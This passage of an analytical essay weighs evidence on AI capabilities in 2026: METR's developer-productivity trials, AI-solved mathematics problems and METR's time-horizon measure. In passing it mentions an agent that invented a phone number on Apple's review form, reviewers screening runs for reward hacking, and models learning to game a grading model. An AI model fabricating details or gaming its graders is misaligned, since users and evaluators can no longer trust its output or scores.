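Jeremy Kahn of Fortune, whom Nolan cites, argued that coding is unusually easy to automate because software can test the results. A lawyer can't run a contract to see whether it fails. If Kahn is right, programmers were the first to be amazed because their work is easy to test, and their amazement is weak evidence of what will happen in other jobs.

Later progress fits this view fairly well but doesn't prove it. In autumn 2026, One Useful Thing's *30 Months on the Exponential (in Charts)* described AI's abilities as still very uneven. AI had gone from terrible to superhuman at mathematical problems, which often have checkable answers, but it still wrote long texts poorly. The article also described an agent that researched, designed and illustrated a set of charts in minutes, which would have taken the article's author hours. So agents are clearly useful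 outside code, even where a person has to judge the result.

Another objection is that turning a prototype into a product takes more work. Someone has to make it secure, keep it running and fix it when other software changes. Stanford Law School's *When Claude Code Meets Apple's App Store*, a commentary from April 2026, considers a developer trying to get an app built with Claude Code past Apple's reviewers. Apple requires accurate privacy disclosures and has standards for security, performance and accessibility. The commentary finds that Claude Code is fast at planning screens and producing routine code, but argues that people still have to do the privacy, security and submission work. It concludes that being very good at one phase of a project doesn't amount to general intelligence.

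The commentary is more of an argument than a trial. It doesn't report whether Apple accepted an app or how many times Claude Code failed. Its claim that Claude Code can't handle these late stages independently also looks too strong, since the agent that Kapoor and colleagues tested got a simple app into the App Store almost unaided. But that agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form, which is the sort of error that worries the commentary's author.

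METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, has better evidence on whether working code is good enough to keep. It asked four open-source maintainers to review 296 AI-written code changes, without telling them which changes came from AI. Most of the changes had passed the automatic tests in SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench that people have checked for faulty problems. Reviewers can be inconsistent, so METR also gave them human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, and they approved only 68% of those. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that, even after adjusting for this, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the tests. Some were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

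The agents had only one try and no feedback, whereas a human developer would normally revise the work after a review. The newest model tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out before Opus 4.5. The results show how far a test score can overstate the amount of usable work, but not that today's agents would do as badly.

### METR's 2025 trial

Nearly everything programmers reported that winter was their own impression, and METR had already found that such impressions could be badly wrong. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. The projects had strict standards and averaged 1.1 million lines of code. The developers listed 246 real tasks and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated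 coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on each task. Because the developers defined the tasks first, AI couldn't make them look more productive by producing longer code or splitting the work into more pieces.

Most worked in Cursor's code editor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet when they could use AI. They had predicted that AI would cut the time they needed by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but they actually took 19% longer. Outside experts also wrongly expected AI to save time, with economists predicting a saving of 39% and machine learning specialists 38%.

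The slowdown finding is now out of date. The trial used tools from the first half of 2025, and only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before. The developers also knew their projects so well that an assistant had less to offer. Becker and colleagues warned that the result might not hold for other kinds of work or for later models.

The gap between belief and measurement is still a reason to doubt what programmers said that winter, especially about speed. Steve Yegge, a veteran engineer quoted by Nolan, said that Claude Code gives a tenfold boost. Lawson's 90% figure is easier to trust, because programmers can see who wrote their code much more easily than judge how long it would have taken without help.

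### What METR and others have found since

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. By February 2026 it had data on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI now reduced the time taken by 18% for the returning developers and by 4% for the new ones. The uncertainty ranges were wide, from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning developers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones, and both include the possibility that AI had no effect.

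METR considers even these figures unreliable, because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and between 30% and 50% of those surveyed said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20 hours.

This can hide a large effect. Suppose AI saves a developer 10% of the time on eight two-hour tasks and cuts two 20-hour tasks to two hours each. The total falls from 56 hours to 18.4, a saving of 67%. If the developer leaves the two long tasks out of the trial, the measured saving is only 10%.

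METR therefore thinks the true benefit was probably larger than it measured, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) says that recent models speed developers up materially. This is a reasonable reading, but nobody knows how large the speedup is. The developers held back tasks because they expected AI to help with them, and such expectations were wrong in the first trial.

Other methods give higher numbers but have their own problems. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) estimated that seven METR staff did the tasks they gave Claude Code between 1.5 and 13 times as fast as they would have without it, and treats this as a rough upper limit on their overall productivity gain. In a survey of 349 technical workers in early 2026, METR (2026) found that the median respondent reported working three times as fast. Median estimates of how much more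 valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times. Speed can increase more than value when AI makes it easy to build something that isn't worth much, such as an elaborate dashboard for a small project.

METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more measures of value. METR could inspect public work by two of them and concluded that both had overstated their gains.

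Data on finished software suggest that as agents speed up coding, other steps limit output. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, compared 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Agents made coding more productive, but reviews took longer and more changes needed revision, so only part of the gain reached the firms' output. IT Brew's *Do AI coding tools actually make developers more productive?* reports an even larger gap in a study of over 100,000 developers by researchers at MIT and the Wharton School. Agents that worked alongside a developer increased lines of code by 741% but software releases by only 20%. On a definition of AGI based on paid work, this is a strong reason to doubt that coding agents had reached it, since people still did the work that limited how much software got finished.

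It is also a reason to be cautious about a calculation by Thomas Kwa of METR. Anthropic had reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its staff added eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Assuming that each line was as good and as concise as before, Kwa (2026) concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled the output of Anthropic's researchers. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagreed.

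In November 2026 METR published a broader study of Anthropic, after 11 weeks of examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its earlier pace, and that METR tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to help from AI. Estimates of the speedup ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the analysis. METR saw no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, which is a better reason to expect AGI sooner than anything in Sequoia's essay. But much of the evidence came from tasks with clear answers, and outsiders can't check most of it. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR had found most informative.

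## Open mathematical problems solved by AI in 2026

Mathematics has clearer answers than most software work, because a program can check a finished proof line by line. AI has also given its strongest demonstrations of capability so far in mathematics. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents under one researcher wrote in 11 days. On October 6 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, and on October 26 it announced that it had refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis and proved the local smoothing conjecture. On November 20 the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge and Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, perhaps the most famous open problem. According to an account that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Claude pulled far ahead of Alpöge near the end.

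### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

Suppose a host has a list of conditions for a party, such as "invite Ana, or invite Ben, or leave out Chloe". Each condition has up to three parts, and at least one part must hold. Is there a guest list that satisfies every condition? Computer scientists call this problem 3-SAT, and they can translate a huge range of other problems into it. Each extra person doubles the number of possible guest lists, so there are about a million for 20 people and about 10^30 for 100.

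Clever algorithms skipped most of the lists, but the work for every one of them still multiplied by some fixed factor with each extra guest. In 1999 Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed that no algorithm could avoid this. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) says that, for some number *c* greater than zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(*cn*) steps for *n* variables, or guests. Hundreds of papers then used ETH to argue that problems in databases, computational biology and other fields have no fast solution.

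OpenAI's model found an algorithm that beats this limit. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) gives its running time, which is roughly

2^(*C* · *n* · log log *n* / √(log *n*))

where *C* is a constant. The important part is the fraction log log *n* / √(log *n*), which shrinks towards zero as *n* grows. Whatever value of *c* someone proposes, the algorithm eventually needs fewer than 2^(*cn*) steps, so ETH is false.

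The fraction shrinks extremely slowly, though. With logarithms to base 2, it equals 1 when there are 65,536 variables and doesn't fall to a half until the number of variables has 78 digits. *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm* (2026) estimates that algorithms of this general design offer no gain on 3-SAT below about 2^6000 variables, a number with about 1,800 digits. So the result makes no real program faster. It also leaves open the more famous question of whether P equals NP, since proving that they are equal would require a far faster algorithm. Much of the theory may survive in a weaker form. Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, show that researchers can base similar limits on an older hypothesis, from 1990, which the new algorithm is too slow to refute.

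People seem to have contributed little to the discovery itself. Enter.co's *OpenAI dice que su IA refutó la Hipótesis del Tiempo Exponencial* reports that, according to OpenAI, its model found the proof on October 16 and the check in Lean was complete the next day. Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can verify step by step. Hours after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic published its own refutation and said that an internal Claude model had found the core algorithm without human input, also on October 16, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). Models from two companies reached the same result, which is a kind of replication that Devin's videos and Cursor's browser never had.

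Lean doesn't check whether the statement it has verified is the one people care about. Stefan Szeider of the Vienna University of Technology, quoted by Tamindir, pointed out that someone still has to compare the two. The risk of a mismatch is small here because specialists have since worked through the argument themselves. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali had posted simpler proofs within two days of the announcement, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another a month later.

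### The local smoothing conjecture

When a handful of pebbles lands in a pond, the ripples cross, and at a few places and moments many crests meet and form a sharp spike. Mathematicians already knew how bad such a spike could be at a single instant. In 1991 Christopher Sogge conjectured that waves can't stay so sharply focused for long. He proposed a specific amount by which a wave, averaged over a short period, should be smoother than it can be at its worst instant.

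This also matters for geometry, because a wave can be broken into pieces that travel along thin, straight beams. If many beams pointing in different directions could fit into a tiny space, they would overlap heavily and the wave would stay concentrated. A limit on how long waves stay focused therefore also limits how tightly beams can pack together.

The Kakeya conjecture is about that kind of packing, for shapes that contain a needle pointing in every direction. Such a shape can have zero volume, but the conjecture says it must still have the full dimension of the space around it, so in three-dimensional space it can't be as thin as a surface. Mathematicians proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. OpenAI's proof of local smoothing covers every dimension and implies both the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, which limits how concentrated a wave can be when its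 frequencies lie on a curved surface such as a sphere.

OpenAI's model found the proof on October 18, and a Lean version followed a day later. For ETH, OpenAI had recruited Impagliazzo, Paturi and Ryan Williams of MIT to organise a review. OpenAI released the local smoothing proof without named reviewers so that any mathematician could examine and explain it, according to UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results*. OpenAI's panel of mathematical advisers preferred this open type of release and also asked AI companies to disclose how they select problems.

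### Counting the failures too

Selection bias makes these results hard to interpret. In August 2026, OpenAI published solutions, each costing under $2,000, to ten problems that had seen no progress on the main question for at least a decade. Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI didn't say how many other problems it had spent $2,000 on without success. A commenter on Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1% to 5%.

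OpenAI was more open about this in its October 6 release. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI had posed about 4,000 problems. The release included 372 of them, or about 9%, and OpenAI says it fully solved only 63% of those, so the rate of full solutions is about 6%. OpenAI had earlier announced a success rate of 45%, which suggests that the rate depends heavily on which problems are included. OpenAI chose the 4,000 itself, and *OpenAI claims to have solved hundreds of long-standing maths problems* (Hindustan Times, 2026) adds that the company didn't release data on which ones its agents failed to solve.

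A list ranked by a neutral rule avoids much of this problem. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranked open problems by how often papers mention them and found that 32 of the top 100 had been resolved in the previous six months, more than from 1992 to 2025. The earlier record for a single year was four, so the recent annual rate is 16 times the old record.

djbinder's list includes the problems that remain open. A list of only 32 successes would look the same whether AI had attempted 100 problems or 100,000. No AI company chose the problems. Anyone can apply the same selection rule to earlier decades, which provides a baseline for how quickly people solved such problems then.

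The ranking has limits. A problem attracts more papers once somebody solves it, so mentions from before 2026 are the fairer measure. Papers may also mention a problem often because it is easy to state or has many consequences, not because it is hard. The count shows what happened to the problems, but not how much of the work AI did alone. djbinder writes that AI solved some recent problems by itself and that people solved others with heavy AI help.

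ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026) uses a different rule, in which language models compare problems in pairs and judge which is more important. By Leech and colleagues' count, the October 6 release included apparent proofs for 90 of these 500 problems. This ranking is less neutral, because it relies on judgments by the same kinds of model that attempt the problems. Still, the two rules are quite different, and by both of them AI has solved many problems that mathematicians care about.

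djbinder also tested the idea that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Showing that a general claim is false may take just one exception, which a computer might find by brute search, whereas proving the claim takes an argument that covers every case. Among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results, but a quarter of human results over the past decade. The October 6 release had a similar share, 78 out of 372.

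The Riemann hypothesis is also good evidence because people had chosen it in advance. thezvi notes that they had named it more often than any other problem as a warning sign of dangerously advanced AI, so nobody could say that an AI company had picked it afterwards because it turned out to be easy. The proof also surprised forecasters, who a week before the announcement still expected it around 2035.

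### One success and every success

An unreliable AI system can still be great at mathematics, because a proof checker can discard its failed proofs. The relevant measure is pass@k, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts.

An agent with a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt has a 99.3% chance of finding at least one proof in 500 attempts (1 − 0.99^500). An agent that handles each insurance claim correctly 99% of the time has only a 0.7% chance of handling 500 claims without an error (0.99^500). An agent could therefore be excellent at mathematics, where one successful attempt is enough, and still be too unreliable for work in which every case must be handled correctly.

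The website Left to Solve is built on this idea. It lists 57,410 open problems, lets people send their own agents to work on them, and uses a proof checker to determine which proofs to accept. Wrong proofs do little harm beyond wasting computing time. But only 1,939 of the problems, about 3%, are stated in Lean, so somebody still has to write statements that a computer can check for the rest.

More attempts don't always help. If a proof needs an idea beyond the model, 500 attempts may all fail for the same reason. Running many attempts can also be expensive. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours on a famous problem about the equations of fluid flow, according to The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs*.

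The October 6 results were much cheaper. Most came from a single prompt instructing the model to resolve the problem even if it was "open", as thezvi (2026) reports in *New Math from OpenAI*. Leech and colleagues put the computing cost at very roughly $100 to $1,000 per result. If the failures cost as much per problem as the successes, including them makes the cost per result nearly 11 times as high. That is still low for a problem that experts had failed to solve for decades.

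A proof checker can confirm a proof but not an account of how the model found it. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, advised treating claims that a single agent solved problems in one go as unverified until others can use the model and replicate the results. This uncertainty matters little for the theorems, but it matters more for anyone using them to judge how well an agent works alone.

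Without a checker, reliability matters again, because someone has to find the errors. Leech and colleagues report that only 42% of the October 6 results came with a complete Lean proof. Within days, OpenAI had to withdraw three papers, none of which had a complete Lean proof.

### Why checkable tasks improve faster

Automatic checking also helps to improve the models themselves, through reinforcement learning. In this kind of training, a model attempts a problem many times, a program marks each attempt, and the training process adjusts the model to make reasoning like that in the successful attempts more likely.

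Suppose a model solves a hard problem in two attempts out of 100. A proof checker picks out those two, and training on them might raise the success rate to five in 100. Since no person has to read the attempts, a company can repeat this for huge numbers of problems. If the task were writing business plans, someone would have to read all 100 and decide which were good, and experts might disagree. Another model could do the marking, but the model in training might then learn to get higher marks without writing better plans. A proof checker is much harder to fool than a model, and harder to fool than the tests that the C compiler's agents worked with.

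Consistent with this explanation, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of the four measures of AI ability it examined: a general capabilities index, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and METR's measure of the length of tasks agents can complete. Scores for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, rose about two to three times as fast as those for other models.

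All three measures rely heavily on programming and mathematics. Epoch AI warned that progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks whose results are harder to verify, but it didn't measure those tasks separately, so it didn't show that progress on them had lagged. It also couldn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because companies started using it at around the same time as they started giving models more computing power to answer questions.

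The measure that didn't speed up, an index based on the benchmark WeirdML, complicates the explanation. WeirdML tests programming, and a computer can score the results, but models get only five attempts and no outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that companies hadn't focused their training on this set-up. If so, fast progress is possible on tasks a computer can check, but companies still have to train models for them.

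### Whether the skill carries over

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI could cause human extinction, thinks the methods behind the Riemann proof should "make AI very good at anything you can definitely test". In the post, which thezvi quotes, he includes improving AI itself among these things. If he is right, success in mathematics could lead to much broader abilities, even if training on proofs doesn't directly teach a model to write a good business plan. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel cited AI's progress in mathematics as a major reason to expect more capable AI sooner.

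One of the sceptics' main objections is that language models may combine existing ideas well but not make truly new leaps. Tom Zahavy of Google DeepMind has suggested that they "can't jump" in this way. Noahpinion's *The end of the age of heroes* discusses this view but also quotes Daniel Litt, a University of Toronto mathematician and formerly prominent sceptic who had just conceded a major bet about AI. Litt thought that models still couldn't do certain kinds of high-quality research, but expected this to change before long. That was in August, before the ETH refutation and the Riemann proof, which make the objection look weaker. Even if those proofs only combined existing ideas, people already had the same ideas and hadn't found the combination.

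The other objection is that deduction can't settle most questions about the world. Defector's *If AI Can Kill Math, Can It Kill Something More Important?* points out that physicists need experiments to choose between theories that all make mathematical sense, and that an OpenAI researcher used 400 million tokens (the small chunks of text that models process) without producing a realistic quantum theory of gravity. One failure on a problem that physicists haven't solved in decades is weak evidence about AI's limits, but the general point is sound, because an agent can test thousands of proofs in an afternoon, while a new drug or a company's strategy may take years to test. METR has found that models are also improving on tasks that are hard to score. This may be because some of the skill they gain from easily scored tasks carries over, or because companies train for the other tasks separately.

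How much the mathematical results matter also depends on the definition of AGI. GPT-5 already had full marks for mathematics on the scale by Hendrycks and colleagues, so even the Riemann proof can't raise the score. The results are stronger evidence under Chollet's view of intelligence, because a model can't have memorised the solution to an open problem, though it has read a vast amount of mathematics. Under OpenAI's definition they are weak direct evidence, since very few people prove theorems for a living.

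Mathematicians also do open-ended work, such as choosing good questions and explaining why an answer is true. People still played a large part in this work on ETH. Three scientists spent ten days making OpenAI's proof more readable before its release, according to Geekweek's *Sztuczna inteligencja obaliła słynną hipotezę. Matematycy łapią się za głowy*. Impagliazzo told AFP that AI now looks set to do most of the solving and leave people to verify and explain, "until next year, when AI progresses further" (*Shock, vindication, regret*, The Standard, 2026).

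## METR's time horizon and what it says about dates

METR's time horizon counts an agent's failures as well as its successes, whereas in mathematics an agent can fail hundreds of times and still get credit for the one proof that works. METR has estimated the time horizon for models going back to 2019, so it is a natural starting point for arguments about when more capable AI will arrive. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs", according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*.

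An agent's 50% time horizon is the length of task it is expected to complete half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. It reflects how difficult a task the agent can handle, not how long the agent can keep working. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in software, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest, such as picking the shell script out of a list of four files, take a person a few seconds. Looking up a simple fact on Wikipedia takes about a minute, fixing the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes, and writing a script to convert data from one format to another takes 56 minutes. One eight-hour task is to speed up a program for testing trading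 strategies by a factor of 30. A computer scores every task.

METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years of relevant experience, to do most of the tasks as quickly as they can, generally with the same instructions and tools as the agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person needs one hour and another needs four, the geometric mean is two hours, because two is twice one and half of four.

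METR then runs each agent on the same tasks, currently six times per task. Reviewers check suspicious runs for reward hacking, in which an agent gets credit for a task without doing it.

The last step is to fit a curve for each agent. If *p* is the agent's chance of success and *t* is the human time, the curve is

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* · log₂ *t*

The left side is the logarithm of the odds of success. The number *a* is higher for more capable agents, and *b* sets how quickly the odds fall as tasks get longer. At the 50% horizon the odds are 1, so their logarithm is zero and log₂ *t* = *a*/*b*.

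Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of two hours, and its odds of success halve each time the task length doubles. Its odds are then 1:2 (a 33% chance) on a four-hour task and 1:4 (20%) on an eight-hour task. They are 2:1 (67%) on a one-hour task and 4:1 (80%) on a 30-minute task, so its 80% horizon is 30 minutes. If the odds fell more slowly with length, the two horizons would be further apart.

### From one hour to 27 hours

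In March 2025 the best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, had a 50% horizon of around 50 minutes. Kwa and colleagues estimated that the horizon of the leading models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, slightly more than tripling each year. They thought the pace might have increased in 2024.

In early 2026 METR released a revised version, Time Horizon 1.1. It had 228 tasks, including 31 (up from 14) that would take a person at least eight hours. The revision changed some estimates a lot. The estimate for GPT-5's horizon rose by 55%, from 2 hours 18 minutes to 3 hours 34 minutes, while the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57%, from 8.5 minutes to 3.6.

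The revision lowered the time horizons of older models and raised those of newer ones, so the trend became steeper. The doubling time since 2023 fell by about 20%, from 165 days to 131, even though the two trends covered mostly the same models. METR thought this was probably because the new tasks had a slightly different mix of difficulty. For models released since 2024, the new doubling time was 89 days. The doubling time since 2019 hardly changed, but METR hadn't re-tested the oldest models.

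The newest models soon became too good for the revised tasks as well. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reported a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an uncertainty range from 5 to 66 hours. David Rein, a METR researcher, warned that such measurements were extremely noisy. In May, Claude Mythos Preview reached roughly 16 hours, according to Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*. METR then noted on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. When an agent passes nearly every test, there are few failures to show where its ability ends, so a handful of tasks can change the estimate by many hours.

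On November 20, 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which reports results on new, harder tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that public models could reach time horizons of up to 27 hours on tasks with checkable answers, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing about tenfold per year. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried them.

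The 27 hours and Mythos Preview's earlier 16 come from different tasks, and the 16 was at the very edge of what METR could measure. The two figures therefore don't show that progress had slowed to less than one doubling in six months.

### Tasks that need judgment

METR also gave models tasks that a computer can't easily score. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, describes two, including one in which models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. METR had already used a set of rated conceptual arguments in September, when it tested Claude Opus 5.5 before release (METR, 2026).

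In the other task, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of the designs useful. But METR also rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Both findings could be right if the bar is a minimum for competent work, because a design could meet it without being good enough for METR to use. If so, models improved a great deal in a year but still hadn't saved METR's researchers any work.

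This kind of task matters for timelines because an AI system that could take over AI research would have to decide what to test as well as run the tests. The 27-hour figure doesn't cover the ability to decide what to test. A trend for that ability may be slow to appear, since people have to judge every attempt. Matt Putz, who worked on the November update, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

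### Why the 80% horizon is so much shorter

For most work, succeeding half the time isn't good enough, and the AI critic Gary Marcus has objected to METR's choice of a 50% success rate. METR also publishes an 80% horizon, which can be much shorter. When METR first tested Claude Opus 4.5, its 50% horizon was 4 hours 49 minutes and its 80% horizon was 27 minutes, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

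In 2025 the philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple model that predicts how big this gap should be. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, describes the idea. Suppose an agent is equally likely to fail in every minute of a task, counting in human time. It then has a half-life, like a radioactive substance. If *h* is the 50% horizon, the chance of completing a task of length *t* is

*p* = 2^(−*t*/*h*)

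The agent completes 50% of tasks of length *h*, 25% of tasks twice as long and 71% of tasks half as long. Its 80% horizon is therefore 0.32*h*, and its 99% horizon is 0.014*h*. For Opus 4.5, these ratios predict an 80% horizon of 93 minutes and a 99% horizon of about four minutes. The measured 80% horizon was less than a third of the prediction.

Other models also differ from the prediction, though mostly by less. *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) gives the figures below for o3 and GPT-5, *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026) gives those for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* gives the 80% figure for Mythos Preview.

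| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | 80% as a share of 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55 min | 20 min | 36% |
| o3 | 1 h 32 min | 20 min | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 18% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 9% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | about 16 h | about 4 h | about 25% |
| Half-life model | *h* | 0.32*h* | 32% |

The figures for o3, GPT-5 and Opus 4.5 date from before March 2026, when METR corrected a mistake in its curve-fitting. The other two models' figures are more recent and closer to 32%, so the mistake may have exaggerated the gap.

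A share below 32% means that the agent does better on long tasks than its failures on short ones would suggest. Under the half-life model, Opus 4.5's 80% horizon of 27 minutes implies a 50% horizon of 84 minutes, but the measured one was more than three times as long. This may be because the risk of failure falls during a task. For example, an agent might fail early because it has misunderstood the instructions, but be fairly unlikely to fail once it has made a good start. In 2026, Ord similarly concluded that agents' "hazard rates systematically decline as the task goes on".

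Zhao shows that the curve can't establish this, because a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce the same shape. Suppose an agent has a half-life of 40 hours on the easy half of tasks and 30 minutes on the hard half, and its risk of failure stays constant during each task. As tasks get longer, its overall success rate drops quickly at first because it fails the hard ones, then levels off because it rarely fails the easy ones. Its 80% horizon is 22 minutes, less than a sixth of its 50% horizon of 2 hours 20 minutes. These figures are close to GPT-5's.

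Running the same task several times helps test whether the risk of failure per minute stays constant during a task. If it does, four runs of a one-hour task are as risky as one run of a similar four-hour task. The task length at which all four runs succeed half the time should then be a quarter of the usual 50% horizon, however much the risk varies between tasks. If the risk falls as a task goes on, the four-run length should be even shorter. An analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which Zhao cites, found that it was only about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the usual horizon.

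Zhao's own estimates are also evidence against a falling risk for the five frontier models in METR's original data, but they depend on assumptions that can't be tested with the data. On Time Horizon 1.1, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also can't tell whether the risk really rises during a task or human time is just a rough measure of difficulty.

METR's data make it plausible that the time a task takes people is only a loose measure of how hard it is for an AI. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, a GPT-5 agent always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found a similar pattern across 26 AI models. When a model tried the same task several times, its attempts all succeeded or all failed in 83% of cases.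 The expected figure would have been about 60% if success had depended only on task length.

So a 50% success rate often means that an agent can do about half the tasks, not that it has an even chance at each one. Trying again won't help much with a task it always fails. But someone who knows which tasks the agent can do could give it only those, and get a success rate much higher than 50% or even 80%. When the Answer.AI team tested Devin, they didn't know which tasks it could do.

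METR says measuring a 99% horizon would require many more tasks, which would also have to be very short. A few broken tasks could then greatly affect the result. Estimates of the 99% horizon for Opus 4.5 are very uncertain. The half-life model gives about four minutes, while a curve of the type METR uses, drawn through the measured 50% and 80% points, gives about seven seconds. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar rate, since the 50% and 80% trends are very similar. That seems reasonable, but a hospital or a bank couldn't use it to decide how long a task it can safely hand over today.

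### Human testers and tidy tasks

Nathan Witkin, who wrote the Transformer critique, objects that METR's tasks are artificial and that too few people did them. Both objections have some merit. Nguyen and Fithian report that about four people typically attempted each task, and that METR used an expert's estimate for 29% of tasks because it had no valid measurement. The shortage of human data is worst for long tasks, which matter most for the newest models. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had human times for only five of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

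Cost is one reason. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that having two people do each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over $1 million.

The horizon also depends on whose working times METR uses. Kwa and colleagues compared contractors with the people who maintained METR's own code, and found that the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long to fix the same problems. If that ratio applied to the newest tasks, a 27-hour horizon would correspond to 1.5 to 5.4 hours of work for someone who already knew the project. METR advises people to think of its human times as those of a new employee or a freelancer. The agents' results on METR's own code fit their measured horizons when METR used the contractors' times. The horizon is therefore a fair measure of work by newcomers, but it is easy to misread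 as a measure of what experienced staff do in a day.

METR accepts that its tasks are tidier than most real work. Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as whether the task was novel or the surroundings changed while the agent worked. Agents did worse on messier tasks than on tidier ones of the same length, but improved at a similar rate on both. Fox reports in *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress* that one of the paper's authors has explained why he thinks its central findings withstand criticism of its methods.

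The similar rates are good evidence that agents are improving on more than tidy tasks, but weaker evidence of how much agents can do at work, because even the messier tasks were scored automatically. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports a 46% success rate for agents on the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks. A 27-hour horizon would suggest about 90% if the odds of success halved with each doubling in task length.

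In some fields, the time a task takes humans is a poor guide to how hard it will be for AI agents. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's finding that this time had little connection with AI success on video-understanding tasks, and another study that found the same across a broad range of economically relevant work.

In software, the time a task takes people is strongly but unevenly related to its difficulty for AI. Nguyen and Fithian dropped METR's assumption that each doubling in human time makes a task harder by the same amount, and estimated the relationship from the data instead. They found that difficulty for AI hardly increased between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take 30, but rose steadily outside that range. Going from a three-minute horizon to a 30-minute one was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and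 look equally large on METR's chart. On data they had held back, their model predicted agents' successes better than METR's type of curve did.

They don't dispute that horizons have grown exponentially, and most of their corrections affect models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. For forecasts, the bigger worry is another flat or steep stretch beyond 30 hours, where METR has had almost no data. A flat stretch would make horizons rise quickly with little real improvement, and a steep one could make them stall while models kept getting better.

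### Extrapolating to a year of work

A full-time work-year is about 2,000 hours. Going from 27 hours to 2,000 is a 74-fold increase, or 6.2 doublings. At 3.6 months per doubling, that takes about 22 months, so the horizon would reach a work-year in autumn 2028.

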